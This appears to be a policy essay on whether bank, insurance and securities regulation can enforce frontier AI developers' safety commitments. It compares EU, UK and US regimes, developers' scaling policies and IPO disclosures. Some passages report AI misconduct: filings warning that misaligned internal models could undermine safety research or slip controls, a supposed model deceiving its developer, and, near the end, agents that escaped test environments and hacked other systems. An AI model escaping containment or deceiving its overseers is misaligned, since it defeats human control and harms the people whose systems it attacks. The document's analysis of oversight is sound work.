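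The authorities designated 19 suppliers in November 2025, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. Anthropic and OpenAI were still not on the list in early December 2026, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). But Marc Andries, who helps run the oversight programme, indicated at a Paris conference on 2 December that specialist AI developers were likely to meet the criteria in future, although no timetable exists. PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026) interpreted the regulators' remarks as a sign that DORA could eventually apply to these companies.

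Andries said AI companies had expressed interest in joining, and DORA allows a supplier to apply for designation. A developer might prefer one official overseer to hundreds of questionnaires from banks, and might hope designation would reassure cautious customers.

The lead overseer of a designated supplier can request information, carry out inspections and make recommendations. If the supplier withholds information or blocks an inspection, the overseer can impose a daily penalty of up to 1% of the supplier's average daily worldwide turnover for up to six months. For a developer with €20 billion in annual turnover, the maximum would be about €548,000 a day, or roughly €100 million over six months.

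The recommendations are not binding, however. A supplier has 60 days to say it will follow them or explain why it won't. If it refuses, national supervisors can warn the banks that use it and, as a last resort, order those banks to stop using the service temporarily or end their contracts.

Location also makes it harder for these duties to reach developers. The European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors threats to the EU's financial system, warned that the leading frontier developers are concentrated outside the EU, according to Euronews' *ECB tells Europe's biggest banks to prepare for AI-powered cyber threats* (2026). DORA partly addresses this by letting EU financial firms keep using a designated foreign supplier only if it sets up an EU subsidiary within 12 months. But the subsidiary may have little influence over how its parent builds models. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora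 third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reported similar doubts about how far regulators could control cloud companies.

### The UK's nine critical suppliers

In the United Kingdom, the Treasury designates critical suppliers, and the Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA jointly oversee them. The regime took effect in January 2025 but applied to no suppliers for its first 18 months. The Treasury Committee's deadline for designating major AI and cloud providers was the end of 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*.

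The first four designations, of companies in the Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle groups, took effect on 13 July 2026. On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, according to Wraight's *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (2026). None of the nine is a specialist AI developer. The government expects to designate only a small number of companies. The committee welcomed the July designations but said the government might need to consider specific AI firms as their use in finance grows, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the Critical Third Parties regime* (2026).

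Google builds frontier models, and its sister company is already under oversight in both the EU and the UK. But the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* explains that UK oversight covers only the systemic services a designated company provides to the financial sector. If many British banks came to depend on a Google model through Google Cloud, the regulators might be able to examine how reliably Google provides it, but they would have no comparable reason to examine how Google trained a model for its search engine.

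The British powers are stronger than the EU's in one respect, which is that the regulators can make binding rules for designated suppliers. These include broad requirements to act prudently and with due skill, care and diligence. The regulators have also published a statement on how they expect suppliers to interpret the rules, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). A designated developer would therefore be in much the same position as a bank, bound by broad duties that are explained in guidance. The regulators could give it directions, censure it publicly, or restrict its services to financial firms, but Parliament did not give them power to fine it.

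Regulators also need to know which developers banks depend on. A bank may buy fraud software from one company without realising that the software sends every payment to another company's model. According to Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system* (2026), UK firms will have to report more about their suppliers from 2027. This should make these connections easier to find.

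### An American power from 1962

The United States has no equivalent public list. Under the Bank Service Company Act of 1962, a federal banking agency can regulate and examine certain services that an outside company performs for a bank as if the bank were performing them "on its own premises". The agencies don't have to designate the company first, and they don't publish which suppliers they examine, so outsiders can't tell whether they have examined a frontier developer under the Act.

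The Act covers tasks such as sorting cheques and preparing statements, along with other "clerical, bookkeeping, accounting, statistical, or similar functions". A model that calculates which payments look fraudulent plausibly performs a statistical function. The case is weaker for a general chatbot that helps the bank's lawyers draft letters. After *Loper Bright*, judges would decide whether the Act covers either tool without deferring to the agencies' view.

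The agencies have used their authority over suppliers before. In 2012 Hurricane Sandy disrupted services at Jack Henry, which processes transactions for many small banks. The next year the agencies reached a formal agreement with the company that required it to plan better for disasters. A developer whose model stopped working at hundreds of banks could face similar demands.

| | European Union | United Kingdom | United States |
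|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does direct oversight cover? | 19 designated suppliers | Nine designated suppliers | Companies that perform covered services for banks |
| Is a specialist frontier developer among them? | No | No | No public list |
| What can the overseer do? | Demand information, inspect and recommend changes | Demand information, investigate, make binding rules and give directions | Examine and regulate the service |
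| What is the last resort? | Make banks stop using the supplier | Stop the supplier from serving financial firms | Enforcement orders, or pressure on the banks |

### Developers with licensed relatives

Selling a model to a bank does not normally require a financial licence, and critical-supplier status is not a licence. But some developers have related companies that need one. Google's payment subsidiaries hold licences in the United States and Europe. X Payments, which belongs to the same corporate group as the developer xAI, has money-transmitter licences in most US states. The Chinese developer DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a registered hedge-fund manager with the same founder.

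The duties that come with these licences apply only to the financial activity. X Payments must safeguard its customers' money and take steps to prevent money laundering. If it used an xAI model to freeze suspicious accounts, a state examiner could ask how it had tested the model and what happened to customers whose accounts it froze by mistake. xAI would then be a supplier within the same corporate group, like the sister company that built TSB's failed computer platform. The examiner could not use the payment licence to make xAI test an unrelated chatbot or delay its release.

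A developer can also arrange its business to avoid needing a licence. When OpenAI introduced purchases inside ChatGPT in 2025, it relied on the payments company Stripe and on the merchants to process them, so it did not have to hold customers' money itself.

Investment advice could be harder to separate from the model. US law generally treats a business as an investment adviser if it gives advice about securities for compensation, with an exception for publishers of impersonal advice. A chatbot that analyzes a paying subscriber's savings and recommends which shares to sell looks more like an adviser than a publisher. If a court agreed, the developer would owe the subscriber a fiduciary duty, but only for the advice.

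### Whom supervisors called after Mythos

In April 2026 supervisors had to respond quickly to a developer over which they had little direct authority. Anthropic had found in internal tests that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could discover hidden software flaws faster than any existing tool or human effort. Notice & Comment's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings* describes how Anthropic decided not to release the model publicly and gave a small group of vetted companies access for defensive work. No bank supervisor ordered the restriction.

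On 7 April the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Federal Reserve's chair, Jerome Powell, summoned the heads of large banks to the Treasury. They wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risks from Anthropic's Mythos and similar models and were taking precautions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). The heads of Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo attended (OODA Loop's *Powell, Bessent discussed Anthropic's Mythos AI cyber threat with major U.S. banks*). A White House adviser, Kevin Hassett, later confirmed the meeting on television (Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say*, 2026).

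In Britain, Andrew Bailey said Anthropic might have "found a way to crack the whole cyber risk world open". Meg Hillier, the chair of the Treasury Committee, complained that the Treasury was still not using its powers over critical suppliers (Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026)). Designating Anthropic as a critical supplier might not have helped in April, because the regime protects the services a supplier provides to finance. The immediate danger was that somebody might use such a model to attack a bank, whether or not the bank was a customer of the developer.

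Eurozone banks faced this danger without access to the model. Large US banks had early access and were rushing to fix weaknesses in their systems, according to Aaj News' *ECB urges banks to brace quickly for AI-assisted cyberattacks* (2026). Frank Elderson, a senior supervisor at the European Central Bank (ECB), told eurozone banks in May that "lack of access is not an excuse for inaction". The ECB supervises the eurozone's largest banks but could not make Anthropic admit them to its programme. Under DORA, it can demand plans and security tests from banks but cannot supply them with the model, as ActuIA's *AI & Banks* pointed out.

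The ECB made its most detailed demands in a letter of 7 July, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026), which told the heads of the largest banks to submit an action plan by 31 October. The banks were to fix software flaws faster, improve their monitoring and check whether they managed suppliers well enough. An annex suggested that contracts with technology suppliers also provide for rapid repairs. The ECB linked its requests to DORA and to banks' unresolved examination findings, so a bank could hardly treat the plan as optional, even though the letter is not a new law.

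In return, the ECB moved the deadline for banks' annual questionnaire on technology risk from September 2026 to February 2027 and agreed to consider other changes case by case. The industry body AFME had asked supervisors to cancel the questionnaire and postpone some security tests, because both took up the time of specialists needed for repairs. The journalist Francesco Canepa reported that the Federal Reserve and the Bank of England took a softer tone than the ECB that week.

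Supervisors asked much less of developers. In *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (2026), the three European Supervisory Authorities reported that they had asked designated suppliers how they were managing the new risks, and that they planned to cover the subject in their 2027 examinations. The designated suppliers included cloud companies but not Anthropic or OpenAI. For developers' own duties, the authorities pointed to the EU's AI Act, which requires documentation and cybersecurity measures from companies that build the most capable general-purpose models.

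By December, software makers were under pressure too. *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (Clancy, 2026) reported calls for the authorities to act on big technology companies' poor record of fixing flaws. A bank that installs a fix within an hour of receiving it can still be exposed for months if the software's maker is slow to write it.

### When most banks use the same few models

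In the 2024 UK survey, the three model suppliers that firms named most often accounted for 44% of all mentions of model suppliers, according to Lewis Silkin's *FCA and Bank of England release insights on use of AI* (2024). This is only a rough measure of dependence because it does not account for spending or importance. Members of a Bank of England working group on AI also found that the supply of models and computing power is concentrated, with few alternatives (Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026)).

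Concentration among model developers can help supervisors. If three developers serve most banks, an overseer can learn a great deal from three inspections, and the banks can agree on one set of questions instead of each sending its own. A developer would also find it harder to dismiss a request from 200 banks than from one.

But the same dependence makes a bank's threat to leave its developer less believable. Suppose a bank has built 30 systems on one developer's model, and moving each to another model takes one employee 12 weeks, mostly for testing. A team of 12 would need 30 weeks to move them all. In 2025 Anthropic promised customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. In 60 days, the team could move about eight systems.

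A supervisor's last resort under DORA, ordering banks to stop using a developer that ignores recommendations, has a similar problem. The order would cause little disruption if only one small bank used the developer, but if 200 banks relied on it to block fraud, stopping them all at once could do more harm than the original risk. Developers know this, so the threat has less influence on a developer that many banks depend on.

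Paperjam's *La BCE alerte sur la dépendance aux géants de l'IA* reports that in November 2026 the ECB recommended that financial firms map their dependence on AI and cloud suppliers and prepare fallbacks that use different suppliers and regions. Changing models is probably easier than changing cloud companies, since many cloud platforms offer models from several developers. But a backup model on the same platform won't help if the whole platform fails.

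DORA requires firms to test their exit plans for critical or important functions. A supervisor could ask the bank in the example to run its fraud checks on the fallback model for a weekend and count the frauds it misses. If the results were acceptable, the bank could negotiate knowing that it could leave.

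## Which frontier safety commitments gain force this way

A bank that can leave its developer has some bargaining power, but it will use it to get what the bank needs. Developers have promised the public much more than that. A bank's duties may strengthen a developer's promise to keep a model secure, but few banks have any reason to insist that a developer stop building a model.

### What the developers promised

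At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Others had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and to publish a framework explaining them. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds.

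But each company sets its own thresholds, so it can change one and still claim to have kept the Seoul promise. The three best-known frameworks also make allowances for competitive pressure.

Anthropic's framework has changed the most. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. Version 3.0 replaced that promise in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and states that the company "cannot commit to following" the recommendations on its own. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace.

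Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the second, every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures that Anthropic has yet to match. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that rewriting the policy broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions.

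The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. It requires safeguards before release for models with "High" capability, and during development for models with "Critical" capability. OpenAI promised to halt development of "Critical" models until it had specified adequate safeguards. But it reserved the right to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

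The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets thresholds called critical capability levels. When a model reaches one, the company reviews a written argument that the model is safe before releasing it, and for some models before large-scale internal use. Google DeepMind notes that some safeguards lose much of their value unless other developers adopt them too.

### Where a bank's interests overlap with the public's

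Commitments to secure a model's weights may gain force this way. Weights are the numbers a model learned in training, and a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. A bank cares more about its customers' data, but the same staff accounts, passwords and monitoring systems may protect both. An audit that a bank demands to protect its data can therefore make the weights safer too, but not if the developer keeps them on separate servers that the bank's auditors never see.

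Developers' testing commitments overlap less with what banks need. A bank needs to know how often a model mistakes a genuine payment for fraud, while developers' frameworks mostly address catastrophic risks. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026 the company completed a goal of finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as hundreds of outside participants could. A bank examiner has no reason to ask for those results. A bank also cannot make a developer share a model with a government's testers. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of four major developers had yet to provide the pre-release access they had agreed to at an earlier summit.

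Under the EU's DORA, a bank must notify its supervisor of a major technology incident within 24 hours of becoming aware of it, so it has good reason to make its suppliers report quickly. US securities rules also require a listed company to disclose a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material. The theft of a developer's model weights could easily be material, since they may be its most valuable asset. Neither duty clearly covers a model that deceives its developer during an internal experiment without disrupting any service.

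The gap matters because developers use their most capable models internally first. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argued that for certain kinds of misaligned behaviour, catastrophic harm from customers' use was unlikely compared with harm from internal use. A bank that has not bought a model has no contract covering it, so its supervisor has nothing to examine.

Banks' interests can conflict with a developer's promise to halt. When Anthropic restricted Mythos, eurozone banks wanted access to it but could not get it. A bank that already uses a model to block fraud also wants the service to continue, and DORA requires its contract to provide an adequate transition period. A developer that switched the model off overnight after discovering a serious danger might break that contract by keeping its safety promise, unless the two sides had agreed on an exception.

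| Promise | Does a financial duty cover the same risk? | Whom does it bind? | What evidence could a supervisor demand? | What is the strongest sanction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect model weights | Partly, where the same controls protect customers' data | Banks and insurers; suppliers designated as critical | Security audits, attack tests, access records | Cutting the supplier off from financial firms |
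| Test before release | Partly, for the uses a financial firm makes of the model | Banks and insurers | The developer's test results and the firm's own | Ordering the firm to stop using the model |
| Report incidents | Yes, if the incident affects a financial service or is material to investors | Banks and insurers; designated suppliers; listed developers | Notices, logs, a timeline of who knew what | Fines; cutting the supplier off |
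| Publish results | Only a duty not to mislead investors | Developers that sell securities | Unpublished results, drafts, emails | Penalties and damages to investors |
| Keep capability thresholds | Only a duty not to mislead investors about them | Developers that sell securities | Board papers about the change | Penalties and damages, but the new threshold stands |
| Halt development or release | No | Nobody | Board papers, if a statement about halting misled investors | None for refusing to halt |

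The answers in the table apply to a developer whose only ties to finance are selling to financial firms or raising money from investors. They describe powers that a supervisor may never use.

### A developer raises its threshold

A hypothetical developer, listed in New York, sells a fraud-detection service to 300 banks. In its safety framework, it commits to giving only vetted security companies access to any model that can break into a realistic test network without human help in more than 20% of attempts. Its newest model succeeds in 35%. In June, a month after selling shares, the developer raises the threshold to 50% and releases the model to everyone.

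A bank supervisor would first ask whether the change affected the fraud service. It probably did not, since the service still runs on an older model and catches as much fraud as before. If a bank's contract required notice of changes to the safety framework, the bank could complain that it got none, or perhaps leave. But if it left, it would lose a good service, and the new model would be just as available to criminals.

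The supervisor could do more by treating the release as a threat to every bank, including those that buy nothing from the developer. It could demand that banks repair flaws faster and improve their monitoring, as the ECB did in July 2026. US examiners could also criticise a bank that left serious flaws unrepaired. The banks would do all of this work, and the threshold would stay at 50%.

An insurance supervisor would look at insurers that cover businesses against cyberattacks. Suppose one of these insurers has sold 1,000 policies that each pay up to $4 million. It has assumed that a single attack could hit 2% of its customers at once and cost $80 million. With the new model on sale, its analysts think criminals could use one software flaw against 15% of its customers, which would cost $600 million, more than the insurer's $500 million in capital.

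The supervisor could make this insurer buy reinsurance, hold more capital or sell fewer policies. The insurer would then charge its customers more or exclude some attacks from cover, so the businesses that criminals might attack would pay for the developer's decision. An insurer that also covers the developer's own liability has more influence, because it could require the developer to restore the 20% threshold as a condition of that cover.

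That influence depends on insurers being able to offer cover large enough to matter. Anthropic told investors that a catastrophic AI incident might exceed the capacity of any single insurer, and potentially of the whole industry (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). A developer that cannot buy enough insurance against its worst risk has less to lose by ignoring an insurer's conditions.

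A securities regulator could question the developer itself, but only about what it told investors. The crucial evidence would be when the developer decided to change the threshold:

- If the board decided in April and the May prospectus still promised restrictions above 20%, the prospectus was misleading when investors bought the shares.
- If the board decided in June after a new analysis, the May statement was true when the developer made it.
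- If the prospectus described the threshold as something the developer "may revise at any time", the regulator would need evidence that a revision was already under way.

Even with evidence from April, the regulator would have to show that a reasonable investor would have cared. Many investors might have welcomed the higher threshold, because an unrestricted model brings in more money. Buyers' claims would also depend on the share price, though the risk to the public would be the same whether it rose or fell. If the shares rose from $50 to $54 on the news, buyers would have lost nothing and would have little to sue over. If the shares fell to $45 because a large customer left in protest, buyers could seek up to $5 a share, and the developer would try to prove that something else had caused the fall.

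### What developers have told investors

Several frontier developers answer to securities regulators. Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft have been listed for years. SpaceX, which owns xAI, raised a record $75 billion in its June 2026 IPO, and Anthropic broke that record in November with $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic priced 980 million shares at $83 each, and the SEC declared its registration effective on 18 November (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI confidentially filed preliminary paperwork in June, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). A confidential filing lets SEC staff review a draft before the public can read it.

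Anthropic devoted 69,800 words of its filing to risk factors, more than four times as many as Meta had (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). It warned that misaligned models used inside the company might undermine its safety research or operate outside its controls, and that its ability to measure its models' alignment might decline. Chakravorti (2026) objected in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* that the company had said little about the risks to everyone else and that AI needs a second kind of prospectus. Prospectuses do have this limit, since securities law requires a company to tell investors how they could lose money, and an accident that hurts other people belongs there mainly because it could hurt the business too.

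One disclosure concerned an Anthropic safety threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. A company can reach this threshold if it sees or expects progress at twice the normal rate, largely because of automation. In the policy's example, normal progress multiplies a measure of training effort and efficiency by nine in a year. At twice that rate, the company would make two years of progress in one, multiplying the measure by 81 (nine times nine).

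Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared successive versions of Anthropic's filing:

| Date | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October 2026 | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | It had failed to notice one in time before, and might "imminently meet" the threshold |
| 10 November | It had determined that it met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models |

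Zinner found no separate announcement of the last decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Investors and the public therefore learned from a securities filing, eight days before the registration took effect, that the company had crossed one of its own safety thresholds. This is the best example of a financial duty giving force to a safety framework. It does not prove that the duty caused the disclosure, because Anthropic had also said it would soon publish more about the acceleration. The SEC normally releases its staff's letters to a company at least 20 business days after a registration takes effect, so letters from this review could show whether the staff had asked about the threshold.

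The filing gave readers the conclusion without most of the evidence. The nonprofit evaluator METR had reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's August risk report and calculated that its figures implied progress at 1.97 times the normal rate by mid-July. In the policy's example, that would be about 76-fold growth, very close to 81. But most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company had not yet crossed the threshold. METR also noted that Anthropic had redacted forecasts for future models, which were the basis of the November decision.

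### How careful wording limits liability

Under US law, investors who bought shares in an offering can sue the company over a material misstatement in the prospectus without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. Congress also excluded initial public offerings from the statutory safe harbour that protects many forecasts by listed companies. A developer selling shares for the first time therefore has unusually good reasons to check what it writes about safety.

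A company also has to be careful about describing something that has already happened as a mere possibility. In 2021, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court for western states, revived a lawsuit against Alphabet, which had warned of privacy risks only in general terms after discovering a flaw that exposed users' data. The ruling encourages corrections like Anthropic's, which replaced a statement that it "may not identify" an acceleration with an admission that it had missed one before.

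A true statement about a flexible policy is not misleading just because the policy is weak. Anthropic describes its roadmap goals as "not hard commitments", and its board can approve policy changes that take effect the day the company publishes them. An investor would struggle to argue that such a document guaranteed anything. Courts can also dismiss claims based on broad ideals. In 2017 the Ninth Circuit rejected a lawsuit by Hewlett-Packard's shareholders over the company's code of ethics, which the chief executive had violated, because the code was aspirational and did not promise that everyone would follow it.

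Anthropic revised its policy four times between February and July 2026, and three of those revisions reworded a capability threshold. In July it clarified that the threshold for accelerated research would not count as crossed if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. Anthropic wrote that it wanted to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, though the test looks weaker to someone who worries about any strong effect of AI on research. The company disclosed the change and its reasons, so investors had little to complain about. In November it decided that it had met the threshold, even with the new wording.

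A company can also be held to statements it makes outside a prospectus. City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that Anthropic pointed to its scaling policy in September, after a researcher resigned and accused the company of gambling with people's lives. If a company reassured the public about a safeguard it had privately abandoned, a regulator could argue that investors had relied on the reassurance. In 2024, however, the Supreme Court held that pure silence does not violate the part of the SEC's main anti-fraud rule that covers misleading statements, and a developer that never publishes a threshold has no statement about it to correct.

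Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by the company's conduct and its purpose of developing AI responsibly. This duty gives the board a good defence if it delays a profitable model for safety reasons. The duty is much less useful to outsiders, because under Delaware law only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce it.

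On 30 November, 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A month earlier, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, had concluded from the filing that Anthropic would not slow frontier development on its own, apart from allowing evaluators to work inside the company. The pause shows that a listed developer can hold models back, though securities law did not require Anthropic to do so.

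### Laws that bind developers directly

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes part of a safety framework legally binding. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks from their frontier models and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Unlike a bank's duties to oversee its suppliers, the law covers developers' internal use of their models, and developers must regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from that use.

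New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar but has a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. The legislature first passed a version that would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the act closer to California's.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

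| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who enforces it? | The attorney general | The attorney general | The Commission |
| Must the developer follow a safety framework? | Yes, one it writes itself | Yes, one it writes itself | It must reduce systemic risks; a code of practice describes a framework |
| Can the enforcer restrict a model's release? | The act gives no such power | The act gives no such power | Yes |
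| What is the largest fine? | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, California's maximum penalty is 0.005% of revenue. A European fine could reach €600 million for a developer with €20 billion in revenue.

The EU has in effect copied the financial supervisors' method. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they meet the AI Act's broad duties. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A developer that ignores the code must persuade the Commission that its own methods reduce the risks adequately, much as a German bank must persuade BaFin if it departs from MaRisk. Unlike in the bank route, the duty falls on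 the company that trains the model.

California and Europe could therefore treat the invented developer differently. In California, it could raise its threshold to 50% if it published the new framework and a justification within 30 days. The state could fine it for ignoring the 20% threshold while that was still in force, or for making a materially false statement about the risk, but not merely for choosing a weaker threshold. In Europe, the Commission could assess whether the developer was still reducing systemic risk enough at 50%, test the model itself, and restrict its release if the developer was not.

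Developers can also keep their legal documents separate from their voluntary ones. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its scaling policy, and states in the policy that it addresses laws such as SB 53 in separate documents. If a promise appears only in the voluntary policy, breaking it might not violate the developer's duty under California law to follow its framework, although the state's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk could still apply.

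Developers' voluntary frameworks nevertheless served as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's rules, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the research centre GovAI. Legislation may prove a more important way to make promises binding than any bank contract, but it is slow, and legislators can leave out the most demanding parts.

### The European inquiries

The EU's powers may soon get their first serious test. On 4 December 2026, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web, citing Euronews, reported that the Commission had already asked both companies by mid-October how they contained and tested their models.

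Financial regulators could do little about such an incident. If an agent broke into a bank, the bank's supervisor could ask why the bank's defences had failed and whether the bank had reported the attack in time. If the agent broke into a university, no bank supervisor would normally have a role. A securities regulator could check whether a listed developer had told investors about the incident accurately. None of them could require a developer to build a better test environment merely because its agents had escaped, unless the developer was also a supplier they oversaw directly and the failure threatened its services to financial firms.

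The Commission could demand that change, but its legal authority to do so is uncertain. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers this kind of testing. The Commission, however, considers that a general-purpose model's life cycle begins when its main training starts, so a developer that intends to sell a model may have duties well before release. If the lawyers are right, even the strongest of the direct laws has a gap for internal experiments, much like the one in financial supervision.

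### Is the bank route worth using?

One argument for using banks and insurers is that their supervisors already have trained examiners, who can ask a bank about its supplier without waiting for a legislature to define a frontier model. Financial firms are also large, demanding customers. If they provided 15% of the hypothetical developer's $20 billion annual revenue, they would spend $3 billion a year with it, and a shared request from them would influence it far more than a $1 million fine.

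Some of the changes banks demand would also help a developer's other customers. A developer that improves its staff access controls to satisfy banks will probably use the same controls for hospitals. Every customer who relies on a model benefits if it behaves more predictably after an update. These wider benefits are most likely for security, reliability and notice of incidents, where the developer can make one change for all its customers.

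The objection is that banks' interests differ from the public's. Suppose halting a dangerous model for six months would cost the hypothetical developer $5 billion, more than financial firms pay it in a year. Even if every bank and insurer threatened to cancel their contracts, a developer that cared only about money would release the model. They probably wouldn't make that threat, because they might benefit from the model while others bore the risk.

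An examiner who can judge whether a bank tested a credit model may not know whether a developer's test for biological weapons risk is any good. Asking her to review it could produce orderly paperwork and a false sense of security. Relying on statements to investors also encourages developers to promise less.

Developers can also object that indirect pressure is unfair. A developer that sells to banks may face hundreds of questionnaires and audits, while a rival that sells only to consumers, or gives its model away, faces none. The most careless developer may therefore escape the pressure completely. Anthropic makes a similar argument about voluntary pauses. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei set out principles for legislation alongside his company's voluntary steps. Anthropic would benefit from rules that also slowed its competitors, but that does not make the argument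 wrong.

New York is trying to combine financial supervision with direct legislation. The RAISE Act places the new office that will assess large frontier developers in the state's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. The office's staff could draw on the department's experience of examining companies, and could assess a developer whether or not a bank uses its model. But the office's authority will come from a statute about frontier AI, so it will have only the power over model releases that legislators gave it.
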